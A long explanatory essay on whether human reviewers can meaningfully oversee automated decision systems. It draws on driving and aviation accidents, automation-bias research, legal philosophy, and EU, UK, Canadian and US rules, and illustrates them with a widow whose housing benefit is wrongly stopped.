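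The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. The NTSB calculates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond. The operator had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, which gave her little practice at taking over in an emergency.

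The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and attributed several contributing failures to Uber's poor safety culture. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020 but brought no criminal charges against Uber, an example of how blame can fall on the last person involved. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation.

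Uber had weakened the other safeguards. Five months before the crash, it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Supervisors rarely looked at the recordings from the cameras pointed at operators. Uber also switched off the Volvo's emergency braking during self-driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. When Volvo simulated the crash with that braking active, the car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 simulations and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a British test with a moving dummy also found that the standard car either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

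### Drivers who watched and still crashed

The NTSB's two to four seconds help only if a driver who sees a hazard also realises she has to act. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) tested this with 106 drivers in three experiments on a Volvo test track. The drivers supervised a car that steered and braked very reliably for about 30 minutes. Then the car in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the automation didn't avoid.

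Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Researchers also told drivers about the system's limits and their own responsibility. Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) in the relevant group crashed into the object while looking at it. Some didn't put their hands on the wheel before the crash. Everyone who crashed had reported high trust in the system. Requiring drivers to hold the wheel did not change how they responded.

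Unlike the Tempe operator, these drivers saw the object, but they apparently expected the car to deal with it, as it had dealt with everything else for half an hour. A camera that checks where a driver is looking, like the one Uber installed after the crash, can't detect that expectation.

With only 76 drivers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 39%. People may also take a garbage bag on a test track less seriously than a person on a road. The other 72% of drivers avoided the object, so supervision was useful, but it would be a poor last defence if the automation often met objects it couldn't handle.

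### Automation bias and lost practice

The Volvo drivers' trust is an extreme form of automation bias. NTSB reviews research on a closely related problem, automation complacency, in which people monitor a system too little because it seldom fails. Researchers have found it in simulated industrial plants, air traffic control, aircraft accidents and the grounding of a passenger ship. People are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so improving a system can make its supervisor less effective. The combination becomes safer only if the system's improvement outweighs the decline in supervision.

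Suppose a system makes 100 dangerous errors a year and its supervisor catches 60, leaving 40. An upgrade reduces the errors to 20, but the supervisor now trusts the system and catches only two, leaving 18. The public is safer even though she catches a much smaller share of the errors. But if the 20 remaining errors are the unforeseen cases she was there to catch, she might have caught most of them before the upgrade, when she was still alert. The upgrade could then make such cases more common among the errors that get through.

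More recent examples come from office work, where the pace is slower but the volume is higher. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column published in The Straits Times, describes an eight-month study at a US technology company where generative AI raised productivity but also led to mental fatigue, burnout and weaker decisions. The column also reports that two Wharton academics coined the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's judgement as one's own. These findings suggest that reviewers can stop thinking critically even without an emergency. They don't show how the same people would perform in one, and fatigue from too much reviewing is a different problem from the boredom of watching a system that rarely fails.

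Evidence of complacency also doesn't show that people have lost a skill. A driver may still know how to brake but not expect to need to. Better alerts might help her, while a pilot who can't fly by hand at high altitude needs practice. Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand occasionally for that reason, and the column recommends that other professions follow their example. A council could have its clerks decide some claims before they see the software's recommendation, which would also show whether they can still decide claims on their own.

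### What separated the rescues from the failures

| Case | Time to act | Independent information | Practice | A safe way to wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov, 1983 | Minutes | Ground radar, though only after a delay | Many briefings, but no real attack | Report a false alarm and keep watching the radar |
| US alarms, 1979 and 1980 | About six minutes in 1979 | Satellites and other warning sensors | False alerts were fairly common | Put crews on alert without launching |
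| Air France 447, 2009 | 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning | Attitude and altitude instruments | Rare simulator exercises | Hold the plane steady, which took skill |
| Tempe, 2018 | Two to four seconds for an attentive driver | The view through the windscreen | 73 trips, mostly watching | Brake |
| Volvo test track, 2018 | Seconds | The view through the windscreen | Ordinary driving, then half an hour of watching | Brake or steer away |

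Neither time nor independent information fully explains the results. The people in the nuclear alarms had more time than the drivers, but the crew of Air France 447 spent nearly three minutes in the stall after the captain returned and still never worked out what was wrong. The pilots also had independent information from working instruments, and the Volvo drivers were looking straight at the object.

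It mattered more whether the people in charge used the other source to check the automation. The American warning system had separate sensors, and commanders consulted them before deciding whether to retaliate. On the flight deck, the evidence against the pilots' interpretation was spread over several displays while alarms sounded, and one display indicated the wrong action. The Volvo drivers apparently took the car's smooth progress as evidence that nothing was wrong.

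Waiting also had different consequences in the two cases. The nuclear commanders could check before taking an irreversible step, and holding back was the right response. The car would continue at full speed unless the driver intervened. The software could have braked first and let her cancel, but a car that often brakes for false alarms will cause rear-end crashes, and an airliner has no comparable way to stop.

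The five incidents in the table can't establish which factor matters most, because people remember them for their dramatic endings and several conditions changed together from one to the next. Still, they are consistent with Bainbridge's practical point that a person is a plausible safeguard when a failure leaves time to compare sources and a harmless way to pause, but a very doubtful one when she must notice, understand and correct the failure within a few seconds.

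By that standard, the clerk who receives the widow's claim is well placed to step in. She has days to check it, with a bank statement and a telephone to help. She handles claims all the time, and the council can keep paying while she checks. The council could easily remove these advantages by stopping payments automatically at midnight, or by expecting her to clear 200 files in an eight-hour day. That workload would leave her less than two and a half minutes per file, and she might not get as far as the undertaker's name.

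## Why should a person answer for a decision no rule foresaw?

Two councils might each wrongly stop the benefits of five claimants in every thousand, one using clerks who read the files and decide, the other using software that decides alone. If claimants still have good reason to prefer the council with clerks, it would have to be that a person ought to make such decisions, or at least answer for them, since the clerks are no more accurate than the software.

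A person can answer for a decision they did not make, as a council leader can when software made it. It is also possible for a clerk to make a decision that nobody ever has to answer for.

### Rules that need correcting

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that laws have to be general, although on some matters no general statement is right every time. When a case comes up that the lawmaker overlooked, he says, a judge should decide it as the lawmaker would have if he had been there. Aristotle calls this correction equity and compares it to the lead rulers used by builders on Lesbos, which bent to fit the stone.

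Suppose a benefit rule counts all money that enters a claimant's account as income. Whoever wrote it was thinking of wages and business income, and would hardly have wanted it to count money collected to help a widow pay for her husband's funeral. Software could read the widow's bank statement perfectly and still reach the wrong result, because the rule itself is at fault.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that the wording of a rule also leaves some cases unsettled. A ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers a car, but it's unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. The people who made the rule never thought of toy cars, so they never decided how much quiet to give up for the children's fun. Hart thought that an official who meets such a case has to make that choice.

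The widow could face a question like this if the neighbours gave more than the funeral cost and she used the rest to pay her rent. If the law doesn't specify whether that money counts as income, there is no correct answer yet to predict. A model could at best guess what officials would decide, and whoever does decide is partly making a rule for the next bereaved claimant. People generally want their rules to come from someone they have authorised and can remove, which is a reason to want a person to decide, regardless of accuracy. But it is as much a reason to send the question to a committee or a court as to the clerk.

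The US Supreme Court has insisted on individual consideration most firmly in death penalty cases. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), it rejected automatic death sentences and required "consideration of the character and record of the individual offender". Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, report that under the automatic sentences many juries had refused to convict murderers at all, and that mandatory sentences in general gave more power to prosecutors, who choose the charge. The fixed rule had moved discretion to juries and prosecutors, who didn't have to explain how they used it.

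*Lockett v. Ohio* (1978) dealt with a law that allowed exceptions, but only for a short list of reasons. Sandra Lockett had waited in the getaway car while an accomplice killed a pawnbroker, and her minor part wasn't on the list. The Court held that defendants who face the death penalty are entitled to an individual decision, in which the judge can weigh facts like that one. A list of exceptions drawn up in advance has the same weakness as the rule it corrects, and a council's list of innocent reasons for forty small payments would have it too.

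The Court relied on how serious and irrevocable an execution is. In 2012 it extended the principle to life sentences without parole for juveniles, but mandatory minimum sentences remain common for other crimes. These cases therefore support individual consideration only for the gravest decisions. The Court was also comparing a judge with a rigid statute, so it did not have to decide whether software could give that consideration.

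### Judging a case on its own merits

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, defines individual justice as the idea that each case deserves to be assessed on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. He argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve this kind of justice. By that definition, a predictive system cannot provide it, because such a system works entirely by generalising from earlier cases.

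Binns distinguishes individual justice from consistency and from fairness or non-discrimination. A council that stops the benefit of everyone who receives forty small payments is consistent. If the pattern and the mistakes are equally common among men and women and in every ethnic group, it may not be discriminating either. But it has not given this widow individual justice, because nobody has asked why she received the money. A clerk who asks every claimant might give them all individual justice and still treat two similar widows differently.

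One objection is that people generalise too. The clerk understands the payments only because she knows what neighbours usually do after a death. Perhaps the better distinction is between using general knowledge to find out what this claimant did and holding other claimants' actions against this one. Cen and Raghavan similarly complain that software that predicts how well applicants will do at college makes each applicant answer for the results of earlier students.

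If that is the distinction, software that read the bank statement could also find out what the widow did. The claim that only a person can do individual justice then needs another premise, for example that being taken seriously only counts when it comes from someone capable of taking people seriously. Some people find that premise obvious, and others don't see what it adds if the decision is already right.

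### The right to be an exception

Cen and Raghavan put less weight on who decides. They reject the presumption that a rule suits the person it is about to harm just because it is accurate on average. Before applying the rule, a decision-maker should take enough care to rule out that this person is an exception, and the worse the harm, the more care is needed. When the risk of harm is high, they would presume that the person is an exception until there is good enough reason to think otherwise.

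They think software makes this more urgent because it repeats its mistakes. Suppose five loan officers each wrongly refuse one good applicant in five, for unrelated reasons. The chance that all five refuse the same good applicant is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If the five lenders all use one program with the same error rate, the chance is 1 in 5. (Real loan officers share some prejudices, so the actual gap is smaller.)

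Whether a decision respects the right depends on harm, individualisation and uncertainty. An invented parole case shows how they interact. A man of 61 has served 30 years for armed robbery. Software puts his chance of reoffending at 40%, and if the parole board refuses him, he will wait two years for another hearing. That is a serious harm, so the board can't rely only on the software's good average performance.

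Individualisation means how much of the prisoner's situation the estimate takes into account. The 40% estimate comes from 4,000 released robbers of all ages, of whom 1,600 reoffended. The board asks for the figure for men over 60 who had served at least 25 years. There are only 12 such men, of whom three (25%) reoffended.

The narrower figure fits him better but is much less certain. At the usual 95% level, the true rate could be between 38% and 42% for the large group and between about 5% and 57% for the small one. Cen and Raghavan warn that each added detail leaves fewer comparable people to learn from. More records would reduce this uncertainty, which they call epistemic. Other uncertainty, which they call aleatoric, would remain whatever the board knew. He may stay out of trouble if his sister takes him in and a shop gives him a job, but neither has happened yet. Their extreme example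 is a proposal to lock up a newborn for life because of a prediction that the child will commit murder, which no amount of data available at birth could justify.

So the board shouldn't refuse him because of the 40%. It could interview him, ring his sister or consider a supervised hostel. If it still has solid grounds for thinking him dangerous, it may refuse without violating his right, even if he would have behaved. Tossing a coin would violate his right even if the result happened to be correct. This standard helps a prisoner, because he can't prove from inside a cell that he would have stayed out of trouble.

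Releasing him could also harm somebody. Cen and Raghavan advise decision-makers to choose the less harmful option when they are too uncertain. That is easy to apply to the newborn, but much harder to apply to a robber who may harm someone else. They would let a decision-maker defend itself by showing that any alternative would have harmed other people disproportionately. But they leave how to measure harm to other work, and without a measure the board doesn't know how sure it has to be.

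The right also does not strictly require a person. Cen and Raghavan allow that software could make the final decision if it took proper account of uncertainty. But they think people have an advantage, because a judge can consider an unexpected fact, while most software has a fixed list of inputs. This argument was stronger in 2022 than it is today, because language models can now process text such as a prisoner's letters.

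### The case against a right to a human decision

Huq (2020) concludes in *A Right to a Human Decision* that people have no general right to a human decision when the state gives them a benefit or uses force against them. One of his examples closely resembles the widow's case. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, lost her chance of federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it. Huq finds the case troubling but thinks it can mislead, because it shows a mistake that a person caught but not the mistakes that people would add if they reviewed everyone.

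His main evidence comes from criminal sentencing. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines, in effect a simple formula, advisory. Differences between judges then grew sharply, and in some places almost doubled. One study found that a defendant could get an extra six months by being assigned a harsh judge. Some studies also found that racial disparities grew.

Huq also doubts that a human decision is more respectful. A claimant may have to explain her failings to a hurried official who takes a dislike to her, and she might prefer a machine that doesn't judge her. He doesn't accept that people's reasons are easier to inspect than a machine's, since we can't see into other people's minds either. If she wants mercy, an official may grant it, but nobody can claim it as a right.

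Huq would instead give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". Software is well calibrated in the statistical sense if about 94% of the claims it rates as 94% likely to involve undeclared income do involve it. Huq's standard also includes due process, privacy and equality. Ordinary claimants might gain more from such a right than from a tired clerk. The statistical part does little for the widow, because the 94% can be accurate across claims that look like hers even when the software is wrong about her.

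The sentencing evidence is also less damaging to her than it looks, because judges gained discretion over every sentence, including those the guidelines had foreseen. It is a good argument against letting officials depart from a formula whenever they like, but a weaker one against letting a clerk depart from it when she can name the fact it lacked. Huq himself would keep machines out of decisions that involve moral judgement and decisions with nothing suitable to predict. The question of the widow's leftover funeral money seems to fit both descriptions, so he and his opponents may not disagree much about the hardest unforeseen cases.

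Binns raises another problem with human review, which is that it may reach some people and not others. Suppose a council wrongly stops 100 benefits, half of them from claimants who are comfortable writing to officials and half from claimants who aren't. Of the confident group, 80% appeal, and of the others 20%. Clerks put right nine appeals in ten:

| Claimants | Wrongly stopped | Appeal | Benefit restored | Still without benefit |
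|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 50 | 40 | 36 | 14 |
| Not confident | 50 | 10 | 9 | 41 |

Review has corrected 45 mistakes, but it has also turned an equal burden into one that falls nearly three times as heavily on people who don't write letters. The council could avoid this by checking every stopped benefit without waiting for an appeal, but that would cost more.

### The responsibility gap

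Someone may still have to answer for a decision that software was authorized to make. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that there may be nobody who can answer for what a learning machine does. We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can predict and control what it does. A machine that keeps learning from experience may do things that neither of them could have predicted. It then seems unfair to blame them, and blaming the machine is pointless. Matthias called this problem the responsibility gap.

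The gap depends on how specific a prediction we ask for, even in unforeseen cases, which look like its worst examples because the builders didn't plan for them. Nobody at the council could have predicted that forty neighbours would pay for a funeral, but anybody there could have predicted that a few of the thousands of claims would be unlike all the old ones. The council let the software act on those claims anyway, and it can fairly answer for that choice.

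Some ways of answering for a decision don't require blame. The council can restore the widow's benefit, pay what it owes her and apologise even if all its staff behaved sensibly. In some cases there may be no one who deserves blame, and it isn't obvious that there always should be.

### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018 that people have meaningful control over an automated system when it meets two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. The tracing condition requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, and to recognise their moral responsibility for it.

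The council's software fails the tracking condition. The council has a reason not to stop a benefit over funeral money, but the software recommends stopping it whether the money is for a funeral or from a market stall. Adding a clerk who reads bank statements can fix this, because the software and the clerk together respond to the difference, while a clerk who sees only the 94% changes nothing. A system can also meet the condition with nobody watching, as a car does if it reliably brakes for pedestrians.

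To check the tracing condition, we would look for someone who knew that the software couldn't identify what payments were for. Perhaps the manager who bought it never asked, the clerks had no training, and the supplier's engineers had never heard of the council's rules on gifts. If so, each of them knows only part of the problem, and no one meets the condition. If the head of benefits did know, and decided how to use the software with that in mind, the decision traces back to her, even though she never saw the widow's file.

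Tracking is hard to establish in advance for unforeseen cases. The council cannot test responses to reasons that nobody has thought of, so it has to rely on the clerk's general good sense, and it will find out afterwards whether that was enough.

How much a person can do also depends on how the system involves her. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three arrangements and illustrates them with a route planner. In trivial monitoring, the driver can only accept or reject the single route offered. In an endpoint action, she chooses from several routes. In an involved interaction, she and the software go back and forth, and may decide that she should take the train instead.

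A clerk who can only confirm or cancel is a trivial monitor. She can save the widow's benefit, but she can't tell the software to treat the payments as gifts and estimate again. Chiodo and colleagues see more potential for safety in involved interaction, where a person's answers steer the process. But the more often they do, the harder it is to predict or explain the outcome. If the council chooses a simpler arrangement that is easier to explain, responsibility becomes harder to assign. Chiodo and colleagues warn that the law can make a scapegoat of a person who had little influence on the result.

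### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names this kind of scapegoating after a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an accident they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

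Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But other people had designed a control room that misled them, and managers had kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. The presidential commission described such systemic problems, yet it also wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures. People usually use that phrase in such cases to mean operators' failures, although failures by designers and managers are human failures too.

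Aviation rules can also direct blame to the pilot. Elish points out that US regulations make the pilot directly responsible for the aircraft, although software does most of the flying. An autopilot meets its certification standard as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, as on Air France 447, the software has worked correctly under that standard, and only the pilot can have failed.

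Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s a computerised radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. Its display indicated that no dose had been given, so technicians gave another. Newspapers and lawsuits blamed the machine and its manufacturer. Elish suggests this was because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the fault, and because the technicians clearly had no way of knowing about it. She expects crumple zones to form right after a widely reported accident, when the operator seems to have been in control. The driver in the Tempe crash fits that description, although she was also watching television.

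Elish studied a few famous accidents and the news coverage of them, so her work shows that blame can shift towards the operator but not how often it does. She writes more about public perceptions than about legal liability. A benefits office has no dramatic crash to report, but its log records which clerk pressed "confirm", and that may be enough for an inquiry to find someone to blame.

### Is blame without control accountability?

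Suppose the clerk had two minutes for the widow's file and no access to the bank statement. She wouldn't meet Sterz and colleagues' conditions for moral responsibility, but the council could still discipline her for confirming the recommendation. Discipline would look like accountability from outside without explaining to the widow what happened or changing what caused the mistake, so the next clerk would have the same two minutes.

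People can also be answerable for decisions they didn't make themselves. The head of benefits can fairly answer for a file she never opened if she set the two-minute limit, because she controlled the conditions under which the clerk decided the widow's case. The same goes for the manager who bought software without asking what information it couldn't take into account. If the clerk had had the statement open and plenty of time, but clicked "confirm" without reading it, much of the blame would return to the clerk.

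The drawback of spreading responsibility like this is that when many people contribute to a failure, each can blame the others. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum on this "problem of many hands". The council would have to settle beforehand who answers for the software, who answers for the workload and who must reply when a claimant writes in.

That also changes the choice between the two councils with the same error rate. If the council that uses software has a named official who must explain each decision and can reverse it, the widow can find out why her money stopped and get it back. If the council with clerks sends her a form letter and closes the file, nobody has answered for the decision, even though a person made it.

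## What does the law require of human reviewers, and does it work?

If the widow's council were in the European Union, her legal rights would depend partly on whether the clerk's click on "confirm" counted as a human decision. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone, so an organisation might avoid the restriction by adding a person to the process. Courts and legislators have since tried to ensure that this person plays a real part in the decision.

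### Decisions that software makes alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A decision to stop someone's housing benefit meets that test.

Under the three exceptions to Article 22, an organisation may let software decide if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. A council would probably need the third. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the safeguards in such a law must include at least the right to have a person intervene, to give one's own side and to challenge the decision. It also held that Article 22 is a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes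 it, which helps claimants who would never write to the council.

### A credit score that counted as a decision

The case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given the lender negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA what it knew, it gave her her score and explained roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

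SCHUFA scores a person by grouping her with people who have similar characteristics and assuming that she will behave as they did. The council's software does the same when it groups the widow with market traders.

The Court of Justice held that the score was itself an automated decision. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused loans "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, nobody would have to explain the score to OQ, because SCHUFA wouldn't have made a decision and the bank wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

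So an organisation can't avoid Article 22 just by having someone else act on the score. But the judges didn't specify how heavily that person must rely on it for the article to apply. A bank that refuses 99% of applicants with low scores is covered, but one that refuses 70% might not be. The case also involved two separate companies, whereas the council runs its own software and could explain the result itself. The judgment therefore doesn't settle whether a clerk who nearly always clicks "confirm" has made her own decision.

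### What a reviewer must be able to do

The EU's AI Act deals with the reviewer more directly. It covers "high-risk" systems, which include software that assesses eligibility for essential public benefits. *Article 14* requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, lists five things reviewers must be able to do.

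Reviewers must understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". This duty is the most directly relevant to unforeseen cases. The supplier would have to tell the council that its software detects forty payments but not what they are for. A clerk who knows that has a reason to open the bank statement, even if nobody has mentioned funerals to her. Monitoring for anomalies would help her less, because the software processes the widow's claim the same way as a trader's.

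Reviewers must also remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since the Volvo test drivers knew the system's limits and more than a quarter still crashed. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point to an uneven split of responsibility between a system's suppliers and the organisations that use it. A supplier can put a warning on the clerk's screen, but the council decides how long she has to review each file.

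The third duty is to interpret the output correctly. The clerk should know that the 94% is a rate for claims that look like the widow's, not a finding about what she did.

Fourth, reviewers must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output "in any particular situation". This covers a single odd case, and the article doesn't restrict the clerk to a list of approved reasons, unlike the Ohio law that bound the judge in Sandra Lockett's case. But the clerk can use this power only if she notices that something is wrong.

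Finally, they must be able to halt the system in a safe state, using a "stop" button or something similar. This is useful when a sudden change affects many cases, as the pandemic did. For the council, a safe state would mean that benefits continue while someone checks. If the software also issued the payments, stopping it could leave everybody without money, so the council has to work out beforehand what a stop would do.

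Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features at a distance. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law may waive this check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to arrest or deportation.

The organisation that uses the system must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. A council that expects 200 decisions a day from its clerks might struggle to argue that it supports them, though Article 14 sets no minimum time for a review.

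Human oversight is meant to deal with risks that remain after a supplier has met the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists risk management, data quality, accuracy and robustness among those requirements. The widow's claim is an example of such a risk, because the software makes a mistake even though the council is using it for its intended purpose. Article 14 requires only that people be able to catch such a mistake, and doesn't set a share of mistakes that they have to catch.

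### The duties don't apply yet

The high-risk rules were due to start applying on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them days before. The National Law Review reports that the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July. The new dates, from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, are:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used for public benefits, credit, employment or policing.
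- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery.

Nobody can yet say from experience whether Article 14 works, so the evidence has to come from older rules and from organisations that chose to have reviewers.

### Britain, Canada and the United States

Britain kept the GDPR after it left the EU but has now rewritten Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. If a clerk confirmed a recommendation without reading the file, the decision would probably count as solely automated, and the widow would then have the rights that go with such a decision.

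LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on the British rules, lists those rights as human intervention and the chance to express a view and contest the decision. It adds that review must be timely, competent and more than a token gesture, and that the Act relaxes the old restrictions on automated decisions. The British test is therefore clearer about token reviews, but an organisation has less to lose if its review fails that test.

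A parallel set of British rules covers law enforcement. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), as amended, also deals with the review someone gets after objecting to a decision. Anyone judging whether that review was meaningful must consider how far its conclusion came from profiling, meaning software's evaluation of a person. If an officer reconsiders a case by rereading the same risk score, that should count against the review.

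The same rules let a government minister declare by regulation that certain kinds of human involvement do or don't count as meaningful. A minister could use this power to exclude rubber-stamping, or to approve a quick check that catches very little. The data protection regulator is still developing its view, and the law firm Stevens & Bolton reports that the regulator published draft guidance on automated decisions on 31 March 2026.

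Canada's federal government takes a simpler approach. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, quotes the 2021 version of its Directive on Automated Decision-Making. For decisions likely to have a high or very high impact, the directive requires people to intervene at specific points and a person to make the final decision. Green also cites a Washington State law on facial recognition, which requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact decisions made by state and local governments.

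The rules differ most in how they would treat a reviewer who does almost nothing:

| Rule | What it asks of people | Would a clerk who only clicks "confirm" be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Some part in the decision, unless an exception applies | Perhaps on the bare wording, but doubtful after the SCHUFA judgment |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The ability to understand, monitor, override and stop the system, with training and support | No, if she lacks the knowledge, authority or support to do more |
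| UK Act of 2025 | Meaningful involvement | Probably not |
| Canadian directive (2021 version) | Intervention at specific points, and the final decision | Possibly, since she does make the final decision |
| Washington State law | Meaningful review | Probably not |

### Green's objection to all of them

Green read 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and manuals on human oversight of government algorithms and found three types of policy. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

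He thinks the first type is the easiest to evade, because any nominal human involvement satisfies the wording. It also doesn't cover many of the most disputed systems, since judges and social workers already make the final decision. A right to ask for human review comes too late for someone who has already lost her income, and many people don't know they have it.

He objects to discretion because people use it badly. Police officers in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged the matches correct about three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from risk scores, but mostly to jail people whom the software recommended releasing. Several studies found that judges were harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

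Policies that call for "meaningful" oversight don't define it, according to Green, but they generally require reviewers to be free to disagree, to understand the system and to weigh all the relevant information. Officials are often free to disagree already, with the results just described. To help reviewers understand the system, policymakers recommend explanations, but in some experiments explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. Weighing all the relevant information is hard because seeing a score changes what people pay attention to. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, people who saw a risk score gave more weight to risk and less to other considerations.

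Much of this agrees with the later bail study by Angelova and colleagues. But Green acknowledges that the child-welfare workers in Allegheny County overrode many wrong scores. His evidence, like the bail study's, comes almost entirely from ordinary cases, so we can infer little from it about funeral collections.

### How a reviewer can make a bad system look acceptable

Green also argues that having a weak reviewer can be worse than having none, because her presence reassures people who might otherwise have rejected the software.

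Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to commit new crimes. The Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about the program's errors and about fairness to defendants, but allowed judges to consult it as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so one that never changes a sentence is useless. He argues that if the court didn't trust the program to influence sentences, it should have barred judges from using it in sentencing.

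A reviewer also gives suppliers and managers someone to blame. Elish calls this a moral crumple zone. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The companies behind the software and the police chief all blamed the officers' investigation, though the chief himself had said the software was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the suppliers mainly responsible, because they chose to use the software.

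These examples make the charge plausible, but they don't show how common the problem is. That would require knowing how many agencies would have rejected a system if they couldn't have promised a human reviewer.

Green also argues that frequent overrides indicate a bad system. If officials often have to correct software, the agency should improve it, and if the software leaves out something important, the agency should add it or stop using the software. This is good advice for known gaps. If housing-benefit software regularly mistakes student loans for income, the council should fix the software rather than rely on clerks to catch the errors. But nobody can add every fact that might matter to a future claim. Taken literally, the advice would rule out software for any decision in which something unexpected could matter, including nearly all serious ones.

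### Justify the system first, then ask the public

Green wants agencies to show, in two stages, that a system and its reviewers work before using them. He doesn't want software to decide without people.

The agency first writes a public justification for using the software. It must check that the use shouldn't be banned outright, as Green thinks police facial recognition should be. It then considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the software is, based on open and rigorous tests. If the decision needs little discretion and the software is trustworthy, the agency can rely mainly on the software. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the software is untrustworthy, people should decide without it. In the two mixed cases, people decide by default, and the agency may add software only if research shows that it helps them.

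Green's proposal also requires the agency to test people and software together. He would start with members of the public in a laboratory, because those experiments are quick and cheap, and then test the officials who will use the system. If the results are good enough to put the system into use, the agency would keep monitoring it, for example by checking whether officials override the software more often for one racial group. When he wrote, he found no policy that required such tests before a system was used.

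In the second stage, the public or an elected body decides whether to approve the plan. Green bases this stage on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the City Council's approval before they use surveillance technology. The departments must publish a report on how they will use it, and the council discusses the report at a public meeting.

The first stage would help the widow most. A test with real clerks might show that they can't see the bank statements, or that they don't open them when they have two minutes per file. The council could fix both problems before anyone lost a benefit. But a test on typical old claims would probably still include none that involved a funeral.

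Green's own argument also counts against public approval. Councillors who receive a long technical report may approve it as readily as a clerk clicks "confirm", and their approval would make the system look even more legitimate. Green admits that properly involving the public is still an unsolved problem. Under his proposal, somebody must also still decide the widow's claim on the day it arrives.

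### The European supervisor's defence

The EDPS accepts much of this criticism. It warns against relying on a reviewer to make up for defective software, and it supports public evaluation and approval before an organisation uses a system. It differs from Green mainly in how much it expects better working conditions to help. The EDPS offers its guidance as practical advice, not as an interpretation of the law.

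The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) rejects the assumptions that systems stay within their intended conditions, that they hand over unusual cases, and that a decision stops being automated once a person supervises it. Where reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants organisations to presume that the system is deciding alone and to design the oversight accordingly.

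It also questions whether explanations help with exceptional cases. An explanation of the widow's 94% might accurately list the forty payments, their size and their timing. This would make the recommendation more convincing, because the explanation can't mention a funeral that isn't in the software's data.

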